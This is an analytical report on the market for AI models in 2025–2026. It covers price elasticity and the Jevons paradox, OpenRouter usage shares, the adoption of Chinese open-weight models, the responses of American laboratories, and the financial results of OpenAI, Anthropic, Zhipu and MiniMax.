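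If the price halves because sellers accept a thinner margin, each token still takes as much computing as before, so any increase in use raises the demand for chips. Even with an elasticity of 0.7, sellers would need 62% more computing. DeepSeek's methods did use less computing, but part of the gap between R1's price and o1's was probably OpenAI's margin. The fear about Nvidia made sense only for the part that came from using less computing, although sellers with thinner margins also have less money to buy chips.

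### How strongly do buyers react?

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) use day-to-day price differences between hosts selling the same model on OpenRouter to estimate a price elasticity of demand just above 1. This is the elasticity for a single host, whose customers can switch to another host for the same model. The elasticity for the whole market should be lower, because customers cannot avoid a market-wide price rise as easily. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate in the short run.

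In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) use nearly three years of OpenRouter data to estimate about 0.7 for a typical model. They warn that this may be too low because their analysis, like *State of AI*, compares expensive models with cheap ones and cannot fully account for differences in quality.

R1 might have provided a cleaner test, since the sudden arrival of a cheap rival could have pushed down other models' prices for reasons unrelated to their quality. Zhang and colleagues tried this, but found that competing models' list prices barely moved in the eight weeks after 20 January 2025, leaving almost no price change to study.

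Individual price cuts can have much bigger effects. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra on the platform at large discounts from 27 July to 14 August 2026. Daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and of Terra 5.6-fold, while use of Sol, which stayed at list price, rose only 1.1-fold. If Luna's discount matched the 80% list-price cut that OpenAI made on 30 July, spending on Luna nearly tripled. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) reports identical cuts on Amazon's cloud that day, so customers there had the same incentive to use more.

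Most of the share that OpenAI gained came from other laboratories, and nearly a third of the users who tried a discounted model kept using it. The discounts therefore won OpenAI customers, but they provide little evidence about whether the market as a whole spends more when prices fall.

### Did cheap models cause the boom?

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) claims that R1 set off "an explosion of demand" because cheap tokens made uses such as bulk document processing and real-time translation affordable. The raw figures appear to support this. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter handled 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out, 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in late July 2026. Zhang and colleagues put the total at 164 trillion by October.

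But use was growing at least as fast before R1. Zhang and colleagues' series begins at 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024, so traffic grew about 44-fold in the eleven months before R1 and 14-fold in the twelve months after it. OpenRouter was small and new in 2024, which exaggerates its early growth, but there is no sign of a jump after January 2025. The fastest growth since then came in the first half of 2026, when traffic rose nearly eightfold.

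Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of capability on OpenRouter fell by 71% a year. At the estimated elasticities of 0.7 to 1.1, a fall of that size would raise use roughly 2.4- to 3.9-fold. Use actually rose 14-fold in the year after R1, so other factors must have raised it a further four- to sixfold. The average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because they kept moving to better models.

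Agents and reasoning models probably account for much of the rest, because both use far more tokens per job than a simple chatbot. Zhang and colleagues report that a request from a coding agent grew from about 41,000 tokens to 118,000 between March and October 2026. That growth would nearly triple coding agents' token use even if the number of requests stayed the same. By 2026, agents dominated the largest applications on OpenRouter, and programming made up half of the traffic that it sorts by purpose.

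Cheap models and agents partly overlap as causes. One developer cited by Taboga put an hour of assisted coding at about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek's. Some people who leave an agent running all day would not do so at the higher price. Elasticity estimates based on days or weeks miss this effect, because building a new product around cheap tokens takes months. R1 also made reasoning models affordable, and these use more tokens per question. The calculation above therefore probably understates the effect of price, by an unknown amount.

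Tokens are also a poor measure of chip demand. Most of what an agent sends is cached input, which takes little computing to process, and better chips and software produce more tokens for each dollar of hardware.

Nvidia's revenue is more direct evidence. Taboga reports that it rose 86%, from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, which began in the week of the sell-off, to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. The companies that buy most of the chips were also increasing their budgets. Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud providers to spend about $325 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026.

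Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The evidence is good enough to reject the prediction that R1 would shrink chip sales over the following year. But the rise in sales does not on its own show that greater efficiency caused it, as the paradox requires. Cloud providers also buy chips to train models, and they plan data centres years ahead. No available data can rule out that Nvidia would have sold even more chips if DeepSeek's methods had never spread.

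### Who switched on OpenRouter

Taboga's estimates also show where the new traffic went. For the four American laboratories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), they count only closed models.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four American laboratories | Everyone else | American laboratories' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
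| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four laboratories' traffic grew almost fortyfold over the eighteen months, so cheap models did not take away their existing business. Their traffic nearly tripled even in the first half of 2026, when their share fell sharply. They lost share because other models accounted for 83% of the growth in that period. The "everyone else" category includes American open-weight models and other companies' closed models, so it overstates the Chinese share.

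Price alone does not explain the timing of buyers' choices. OpenAI's o1 cost 27 times as much as R1, yet a year later the American share was only two points lower. Zhang and colleagues find that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of customer spending on OpenRouter in early 2025, weeks after R1 came out. It then lost three-quarters of that share within a month, mostly around the release of its successor. Demirer and colleagues find that open models' share of tokens peaked below 30% in August 2025 and then declined.

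Customers seem to care much more about capability than price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving a model's price multiplies its share by about 1.6, while raising its capability by one standard deviation (a typical gap between models on their scale) multiplies it by about 15. Capability matters most in programming, where a mistake at one step can ruin the whole job. Demirer and colleagues find that customers mostly choose much weaker models for role-play and translation. These findings suggest that Chinese models won so much traffic in 2026 because they had become good enough for coding agents, and that their low prices began to matter only then. K3 cannot explain the shift, since it came out four days before the last week in the table.

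Some of the lowest prices were also temporary. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek launched V4 Flash at a promotional price and raised it in August 2026, once many customers had adopted it. Google had done the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash a year earlier.

Open models handled about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025 but earned only 4% of the revenue, according to Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). They put the average price per million tokens at $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, the four laboratories would still have collected about 70% of the spending in July 2026 with 23% of the tokens.

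### How far OpenRouter represents the market

OpenRouter is designed to let customers switch models easily, by editing one line of text, and everyone pays list price. Zhang and colleagues point out that its data excludes large companies with negotiated contracts and the laboratories' own products, such as ChatGPT. Nagle and Yue estimate that just under 1% of the market for model access passes through OpenRouter. They also note that the data undercounts open models, because companies that run those models on their own computers don't appear in it.

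OpenRouter is an unusual market. In Zhang and colleagues' data, customers' spending there grew between ten- and thirtyfold a year. OpenAI's total revenue grew about threefold a year and Anthropic's about four-and-a-half-fold. *Proprietary vs Open AI Models* (2026) reports that large businesses still overwhelmingly favour closed models, and that by some measures the closed models' share of business spending on AI is rising. It attributes this to most businesses still experimenting with AI and not yet having started to cut its cost.

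The fall from 64% to 23% is therefore best read as the behavior of small software companies and independent developers, who watch prices closely and can leave at any time. It should not be applied to banks or hospitals.

### Companies that use Chinese models

Taboga reports that Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

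Other companies use Chinese models for part of their work. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service assistant relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, alongside models from American companies. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its coding model Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation into why American companies adopt Chinese models. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, Anysphere and the food-delivery company DoorDash. They concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance.

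The committees also found that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from. So nobody has a reliable count of American companies that use Chinese models. The committees' chairmen, who compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment and call for action against them, have a reason to emphasise how far the models have spread.

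### Scientists' choices

Scientific papers are a useful check on OpenRouter's data because researchers usually state which model they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. That left about 157,000 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. The 40% that used a single family of models give the clearest evidence of preference, since researchers who compare models tend to include all the well-known ones.

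The share of these single-family papers using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while the share using open-weight models rose steadily to 44.0%. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 22.0%, while Meta's Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. DeepSeek accounted for only 3.0%, despite the publicity around R1. Researchers have reasons other than price to choose open weights, such as the ability to rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Qwen also comes in many sizes, including some small enough to run on a university's own computers, which may explain its lead over DeepSeek.

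Much of the growth came from China. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers affiliated with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. The figure was 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China, which used other open-weight models twice as often. Scientists outside China were slow to adopt Chinese models, even in a field that values open weights and has little to lose by switching.

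### The $25 billion that buyers left on the table

Nagle and Yue, of MIT and Georgia Tech, tried to measure what customers lose by staying with closed models. In one example, they compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a version of Qwen with 235 billion weights. Qwen scored higher on graduate-level science questions (75% against 67%) and on coding problems (52% against 46%), and cost $0.18 per million input tokens against $2.00. Customers on OpenRouter still used GPT-4.1 far more. Across all models, open ones were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones with similar prices and benchmark scores.

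Nagle and Yue calculated the headline figure in two steps. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that was cheaper than a given closed model and did better on a benchmark. Where they found one, they calculated the saving from moving all of the closed model's traffic to it. The total saving ranged from 57% to 80% of all spending on OpenRouter, depending on the benchmark and on which open model they picked when several qualified, with a median of 70.6%. They then applied the median to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025, which gives a saving of $24.8 billion a year. With other estimates of the market's size, the saving is as high as $48 billion.

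Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports the study's best-known price comparison, that closed models cost six times as much as open ones. Taboga repeats this figure next to the prices of $1.86 and $0.23, which imply a ratio of eight. Both ratios are in the original paper. The sixfold figure comes from comparing prices week by week between May and September 2025, when open models cost on average 15.66% as much as closed ones. The eightfold figure comes from average prices over the summer as a whole.

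Both ratios give more weight to the models people used most, so they don't compare models of equal quality. Demirer and colleagues make that comparison and find that open models cost about 90% less.

The $25 billion estimate is much less reliable than the price gap. It depends on customers everywhere choosing as OpenRouter's do, and on a higher benchmark score meaning a better model for the customer's own work. It leaves out the cost of switching, as Eastwood notes. It also holds closed models' prices fixed, although OpenAI and Anthropic would surely cut theirs if most of their customers began to leave. Much of the saving would move from sellers to buyers, so calling it a loss to the economy is an exaggeration. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers could get part of the saving by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model instead.

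They suggest a more modest reading themselves, in which the figure is roughly what customers are willing to pay closed sellers because of reliability, contracts and habit, which price and benchmarks do not capture. Only some of that spending is sensible.

### Why many buyers stayed

Switching costs mainly keep small customers from leaving a seller. Suppose rewriting instructions, testing the new model and reconnecting software costs $100,000 in engineers' time, and the new model cuts the token bill by 70%. A company that spends $500,000 a month on tokens recovers the cost in nine days, while one that spends $5,000 a month needs more than two years, and by then both models will be obsolete. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its initial ramp-up, so a small company could easily spend its savings on the next switch.

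This helps to explain why Lindy moved and others did not. It also fits what Demirer and colleagues found in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. By mid-2025, about half of the firms used more than one model, but most of those still used a single model for over 90% of their work and were only trying out the others.

Customers may also know things about their own work that a benchmark does not measure. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argued in 2026 that many businesses want to switch but that open models still do badly on tasks unlike those they were trained on. An unusual in-house process is one such task. *State of AI* found that many open models were almost free but had few users because developers did not trust them to work reliably.

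For banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies, the contract can matter more than the model. According to Taboga, they need a supplier that provides records of how it handles data, guarantees where the data stays, and can be sued if something goes wrong. A downloaded model file offers none of this. A host such as Amazon can offer some of it for an open model, but usually at a higher price, which reduces the savings that made the model attractive.

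Chinese models raise a further concern, because Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. The risk depends on who runs the model. A customer who uses Moonshot's own service sends its data to Moonshot, and Taboga notes a 2026 case in which an earlier Kimi model disclosed one user's résumé to a stranger. A customer who runs the weights on its own servers sends nothing to China. Nagle and Yue met organisations that mistakenly thought using any open model would expose their data. Buyers who run a model locally still have to check the weights for hidden flaws, and few companies have the skills to do that.

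A company that switches to a Chinese model still depends on its supplier. The House committees report that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but the next version may not be open or cheap.

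## How American laboratories responded

After R1 and K3, American developers cut prices, released better models sooner, gave away lesser versions, and sold accompanying products that Chinese rivals could not copy. The price cuts went furthest on small models such as GPT-5.6 Luna. The other responses are harder to link to a particular Chinese release, because laboratories plan new models and data centres long in advance.

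### Faster releases

OpenAI announced the small reasoning model o3-mini in December 2024. On 17 January 2025, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote on X that o3-mini was finished and would launch in about two weeks. OpenAI released it on 31 January, eleven days after R1. Mercer and colleagues describe the launch as a response to DeepSeek, but the timing doesn't support this.

DeepSeek may have had more influence on who could use o3-mini. On 23 January Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get it too. OpenAI had previously kept its reasoning models for paying customers, while anyone could use R1 for free in DeepSeek's app. R1 also showed users its reasoning, and Mercer and colleagues note that OpenAI came under pressure to do the same. In early February OpenAI began showing a fuller summary of o3-mini's reasoning but kept the full text hidden, which makes it harder for rivals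 to train their models on it.

The best evidence that OpenAI brought any releases forward is a post by Altman. On 27 January, the day of Nvidia's record loss, he called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", without naming them. One may have been Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, which OpenAI announced on 2 February. Mercer and colleagues, writing that week, mention a conjecture that DeepSeek would make OpenAI rush its next release, but say it was too early to tell. Deep Research must have been nearly finished when Altman posted, so any change to its date was probably small.

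Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3, and Taboga reports that Opus 5 overtook K3 to lead the Intelligence Index. Google also followed K3 with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was unusually fast for a model of its ability. Models like these take more than a few days to train, so K3 could have affected only their launch dates or prices.

Coincidence is a serious possibility too. The five leading developers in Borri and colleagues' study, four of them American, released 29 models in about two years, or one every 25 days. At that rate, the chance of at least one release in the week after any given date is about a quarter. Releases were more frequent in July 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 about a week before K3, so that launch could not have been a response to K3.

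Some commentators speculate that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up. Taboga considers the events of July consistent with this strategy but notes that no public evidence confirms it. Laboratories sometimes have stronger models than the ones they sell to everyone, as when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview before it put Fable 5 on general sale. But holding a model back to surprise a rival would be expensive, because even leading models quickly lose their share of revenue. Unfinished safety testing or a shortage of chips to run a new model would explain a delay more simply.

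### Free models, and who gains from them

On the day o3-mini came out, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger version runs on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a good home computer. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger version performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private.

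Google and Nvidia were both publishing open-weight models before R1, although Taboga treats Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron as similar responses to it. Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, and Nvidia released a large Nemotron model that June. Since R1, Nvidia has released the training data and recipes as well as the weights for some of its newer models, which is more than DeepSeek shared for R1.

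Nvidia gains from free models because its customers need chips to run them. Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens, of which $2 covers the chips and $8 goes to the model's owner. If an equally good model becomes free, competition between hosts pushes the price towards $2. At that price, with a price elasticity of 0.7, the company uses about three times as many tokens and spends $6.17 for every $10 it spent before. All of that pays for chips, so chip revenue about triples, while the model's owner receives nothing.

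Cloud providers are in much the same position as Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to R1 and earn money from the computing without having paid to train the model. Google sells both computing and models, so it has reason to give away small models that run on a phone or a modest server while keeping its best Gemini models closed. OpenAI mainly sells models, so it has less to gain from giving them away. A free model can still attract developers who later pay for a better one, as long as the free one is not good enough to replace the paid one.

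Meta moved in the opposite direction, from open models toward closed ones. It had been the main American publisher of open weights, and in 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that giving away the Llama models cost Meta little because its business did not depend on selling access to models. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. By July 2026 Meta was selling access to a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, so his 2024 argument no longer applied.

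Chinese competition may have contributed to Meta's change of course. A company that gives away a model hopes developers will build on it, and many had moved to Qwen and DeepSeek. Rivals also benefited from Meta's weights. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama on R1's answers, and Mercer and colleagues report that the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning.

American companies have not regained the lead among open-weight models, which is unsurprising because the laboratories with the strongest models have the most to lose by publishing them.

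### What customers buy besides the weights

Taboga argues that most customers buy a service, of which the weights are only one part. Somebody who downloads K3's weights, for example, does not get a harness, the software around the model in a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code. When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the harness finds the relevant files and puts them into the model's input. The model proposes a change, and the harness makes it, runs the program's tests and sends any error messages back to the model, which tries again. The harness also asks the programmer's permission before doing anything risky and shortens the record of the conversation when it grows too long.

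The harness is one of five things that Taboga lists as surrounding a model:

- The harness itself, which decides what the model sees and what happens to its output.
- Tools that the model can call on, such as a web browser, a database or a place to run code.
- Search systems that find current or private information, since a model's own knowledge stops at the end of its training.
- Chips, networks and scheduling software that can serve many users quickly.
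- Guarantees about reliability, security, support and the handling of data.

Of these, capacity is probably the hardest for rivals to copy. Moonshot had one of the best models in the world in July 2026 and still had to turn away subscribers within days. Rivals also cannot gain a reputation for reliability just by publishing a model, and that reputation matters most to customers such as banks and hospitals.

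The harness is easier to copy. Within two weeks of R1's release, Mercer and colleagues found developers writing their own programming add-ons that used DeepSeek's model in place of GitHub's Copilot. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) describes a Los Angeles entrepreneur who runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on a local server for some of the work he used to do in Claude Code, and who considers the two equal for about 70% of his daily tasks. A video creator in Chengdu preferred Claude for complex coding but moved to OpenAI's Codex when Anthropic blocked his account.

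Large companies build agents into their other systems. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, argues that Claude Code protects the company better than any benchmark score. It puts Claude Code's share of the market for business coding tools at 54% and notes that customers have built the product into the systems that test and release their software. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value within six to twelve months, while the cost of replacing such a tool lasts longer. But it puts Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year, only about 5% of what Anthropic was earning by mid-2026, so the figure is either out of date or counts only part of the product's revenue.

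Anthropic still earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by the token and less from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Some of those tokens pass through Claude Code, so the split does not measure how many customers buy only the model. But customers who pay by the token can calculate what a cheaper model would save them more easily than subscribers can.

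Laboratories have two other protections that depend less on software. They sell ranges of models, such as Anthropic's Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, so a rival that matches one model does not replace the others. They also collect data that nobody else has. Google has YouTube and its index of the web, and every provider can learn from its customers' questions and corrections. How long this advantage lasts depends partly on whether rivals can get the same benefit by training on a model's answers.

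### The lesson of open-source software

In the 1990s, established software companies faced free rivals such as the Linux operating system, and many feared that their profits would vanish. Taboga gives several reasons why both free and closed software have since made plenty of money. Free software mainly suited organisations whose engineers could inspect and repair it, while most other customers kept paying for a finished product with support. Sellers of closed software moved into services such as security, consulting and managed databases. Demand also grew enormously because free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, which needed databases and computing of every kind.

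Some established companies even profited from the free products. Microsoft, once openly hostile to Linux, came to support it on its Azure cloud. Amazon built a business around open software that it did not own, much as it now sells access to R1. Taboga concludes that a company benefits from cheap software, or cheap models, if it controls something scarce that customers need in order to use them.

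The comparison with free software has limits. Volunteers wrote much of the early free software, and others could carry on if one contributor lost interest. Moonshot alone paid for K3's expensive training run and chose to publish the model. If it stopped, users could keep adapting K3, but few could afford to train its successor. American laboratories might therefore outlast the competition from free models, as sellers of operating systems could not. Taboga does not rule out that a future open model could overtake the closed ones while remaining much cheaper.

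Running costs also matter more for AI models than for software such as Linux. Copying Linux onto another computer costs almost nothing, but a model needs expensive chips to generate each token. This favours companies that already have large data centres, because they can charge for running models even when the weights are free.

The precedent is also less reassuring for companies whose main product has a free substitute. Sun Microsystems, which sold servers running its own operating system, lost business to cheap machines running Linux and was bought by Oracle in 2010. The purchase also gave Oracle MySQL, a free competitor to its own database. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other products, as Oracle did, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on their models. Taboga warns that such companies' margins could shrink before they have built strong enough businesses around the models.

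### Are Chinese models squeezing American profits?

By August 2026 some observers thought this was already happening. Bloomberg's *Ofensiva de IA da China cria 'zona da morte'* (2026), syndicated in Brazil, reports that five Chinese models released within eight weeks were putting pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. Sunil (2026), in *Chinese AI advances create 'death zone' for US rivals*, explains that the "death zone" in Bloomberg's headline is the part of a chart of ability against price containing models that are neither better nor cheaper than DeepSeek's. Their developers have to cut prices or spend heavily on more capable models.

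*中国AI闪电战* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, cites Artificial Analysis figures that put the cost of the same complex workload at $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. This hundredfold gap puts pressure on mid-range and small models rather than on Fable 5, which is much more capable. OpenAI's cut to Luna's price days earlier is consistent with this. Liu also reports that Anthropic abandoned a planned price rise for Sonnet 5, which cost $10 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2.

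Kai-Fu Lee, who chairs the Chinese AI company 01.AI, told Bloomberg that OpenAI and Anthropic would already be making a fortune if Chinese open models did not exist. His claim cannot be tested, and his company competes with both. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the pressure on American laboratories does not depend on one company, because China has dozens of laboratories capable of changing the economics of AI.

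The pressure was heaviest in video. The same Chinese summary quotes a Bloomberg analyst who said ByteDance's price for generating video was 99% below the market. OpenAI had already shelved its own video model, Sora, because it cost too much to run.

Company accounts are a better test of the squeeze than list prices. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI gave its investors. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures that Anthropic published as it prepared to sell shares to the public. "Adjusted" results leave out some costs, including share-based pay in Anthropic's case.

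| 2026 | OpenAI, April–June | OpenAI, July–September | Anthropic, April–June | Anthropic, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | 18% | almost 50% | 144% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion | about $2.2 billion | about $2.5 billion |

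Anthropic's revenue looks larger than OpenAI's partly because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Growth rates are easier to compare. Both companies' revenue grew by almost half in the quarter when K3 came out and the price war was at its height, so Chinese models were not shrinking either business.

OpenAI cut its prices and grew faster than before. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes this growth to new models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents. At the end of September, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, a quarter above its average for the quarter, so sales were still accelerating. Its margin improved, even though it lost more money, because revenue rose by nearly half while adjusted costs rose by only about a quarter. OpenAI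 is also becoming less dependent on consumers. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that businesses now provide most of its revenue and that advertising in ChatGPT brings in about $1 billion a year.

Anthropic's accounts contain the most direct measure of falling prices. The company told investors that price reductions in new model versions and contractual discounts had lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. Anthropic attributes its lower margin mainly to short-term computing contracts, which cost far more than long-term ones, but price reductions may have mattered nearly as much. With the same usage and costs, another $600 million would have raised the adjusted margin from 15% to about 18%, most of the way back to 19%. This calculation ignores any extra use that the lower prices attracted.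 The quarter also ended before Anthropic cut Fable's headline price in November, so later accounts may show a larger effect.

None of these figures separates the effect of Chinese competition from that of American competition. OpenAI was probably the larger threat to Anthropic, since the two sell similar products to the same large businesses. The margins also do not show how much either company earns on each token, because operating costs include research and training.

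Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Its net loss for the first half of the year, $80.7 billion, is an even poorer guide to its business. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's explanation that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent over the same six months.

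Anthropic's larger risk is its spending commitments. Nolan reports that they total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Long contracts should make each token cheaper to produce and prevent a shortage like Moonshot's, but Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if a cheap rival forces it to sell it for less.

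## How Chinese laboratories pay for low prices

The Chinese companies that put pressure on American prices were losing money too. Zhipu and MiniMax, the two listed companies that depend on their models, each spent more than twice their revenue on research in the first half of 2026, so others were funding much of their work. These losses do not show that they sold tokens below the cost of producing them. A low price can come from low running costs, from investors who accept losses now in the hope of customers later, or from public money, and each leaves different evidence.

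### Does the price cover the chips?

Penetration pricing means setting a low price at first to win customers, expecting to earn more from them later. Below-cost selling means charging less than it costs to serve the customer. A laboratory can use penetration pricing without selling below cost if its prices cover the chips and investors pay for research.

For a company that rents its chips, the basic test is

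$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{\text{rent per chip-hour}}{\text{millions of tokens served per chip-hour}}$$

Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and can serve 4 million tokens in that time, and the seller charges $1 per million:

| Share of capacity in use | Tokens served per chip-hour | Cost per million | Profit or loss per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 million | $0.50 | $0.50 |
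| 50% | 2 million | $1.00 | $0 |
| 25% | 1 million | $2.00 | −$1.00 |

A seller pays the same rent however few customers it has, so a new seller can lose money at a price that would be profitable for a busy one, even if it never planned to sell below cost.

R1's output price easily covered the chip rent, which required fewer than 1 million tokens per chip-hour when DeepSeek's servers were producing about 3.9 million. It is less certain that V4 Flash covers its rent. At 28 cents per million output tokens, a chip rented at $2 an hour has to produce about 7 million tokens an hour to cover its rent from output alone. This is plausible because V4 Flash is less than half R1's size and customers also pay for input, but DeepSeek has not published the figures needed to confirm it.

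If low costs explain a price, other companies that rent chips at the market rate should be able to match it without a loss. Open weights let outsiders test this, and V3's price passed when LMSYS ran the model on rented chips for 20 cents per million output tokens. If a bid for customers explains the price, margins should be thin at first and prices should rise once customers have settled in. Public support is the hardest explanation to detect, because a subsidised chip rent appears in a company's accounts as a lower cost, just as savings from better engineering would.

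### The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers, but it now sells mainly by the token. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (李, 2026) reports that its API revenue rose from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 825 million in the first half of 2026, or 86.5% of total revenue. MiniMax, which began with consumer apps such as its video generator, has made a similar shift. *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (卜, 2026) reports that API and business services rose from 30% to 63% of its revenue.

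| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin (a year earlier) | 26.4% (50.0%) | 17.9% (12.1%) |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss (change on a year earlier) | $292 million (+12%) | $293 million (+111%) |
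| August revenue × 12 | $1.6 billion | over $800 million |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for these companies are mostly for computing. Both companies' adjusted losses grew although their net losses shrank, and the adjusted loss is the better guide to the business.

Overall, both companies therefore charge customers more than it costs to serve them. Zhipu's API business sold tokens at almost exactly cost in early 2025, with a margin of −0.4%, and a year later its margin was 24.6%. These margins are far below the theoretical 85% that DeepSeek published for its own service, but they are probably a better guide to what a Chinese laboratory earns on tokens because they reflect what customers actually paid.

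Zhipu's history looks much like penetration pricing. According to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026), the average price of its API more than doubled from the start of the year, while the number of tokens it handled rose more than 40-fold. It also raised the price of its coding subscription. But Zhipu released better models over the same months, so customers may have been paying more for a better product. Zhipu may also have been too small to keep its chips busy in early 2025, which would partly explain its near-zero margin then. It still competes on price at the bottom of its range, where GLM-5.3-Flash costs about a tenth as much as GLM-5.2.

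Zhipu says its cost per token fell 80% between the start of the year and the end of August. This is hard to reconcile with the 25% margin in its accounts, which is the safer figure. If the average price doubled over the same period, cost as a share of price should have fallen to a tenth of its earlier level, and the margin should be far above 25%. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the margin is an average for January to June. Zhipu may also have measured the saving on a fixed model while its customers moved to larger ones.

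The laboratories' main expense is research. Zhipu's gross profit covered about an eighth of its research spending, and MiniMax's about a fourteenth. According to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), Zhipu's gross profit grew by about 160 million yuan over the year while its research spending grew by 540 million. But its adjusted loss per yuan of revenue fell from 9.2 yuan to 2.1.

Sales have grown very fast since June. Both companies quote annual recurring revenue, which Zhipu calculates by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. Zhipu's figure rose from $1 billion in early July, before K3 came out, to $1.6 billion by the end of August. Its August revenue was about $133 million, nearly as much as in the whole first half of the year. Investors had cut Zhipu's value by about a third when K3 arrived, but its sales kept growing, perhaps helped by the release of GLM-5.3 in August. These annualised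 figures assume that customers will stay, but customers who pay by the token can leave within a day.

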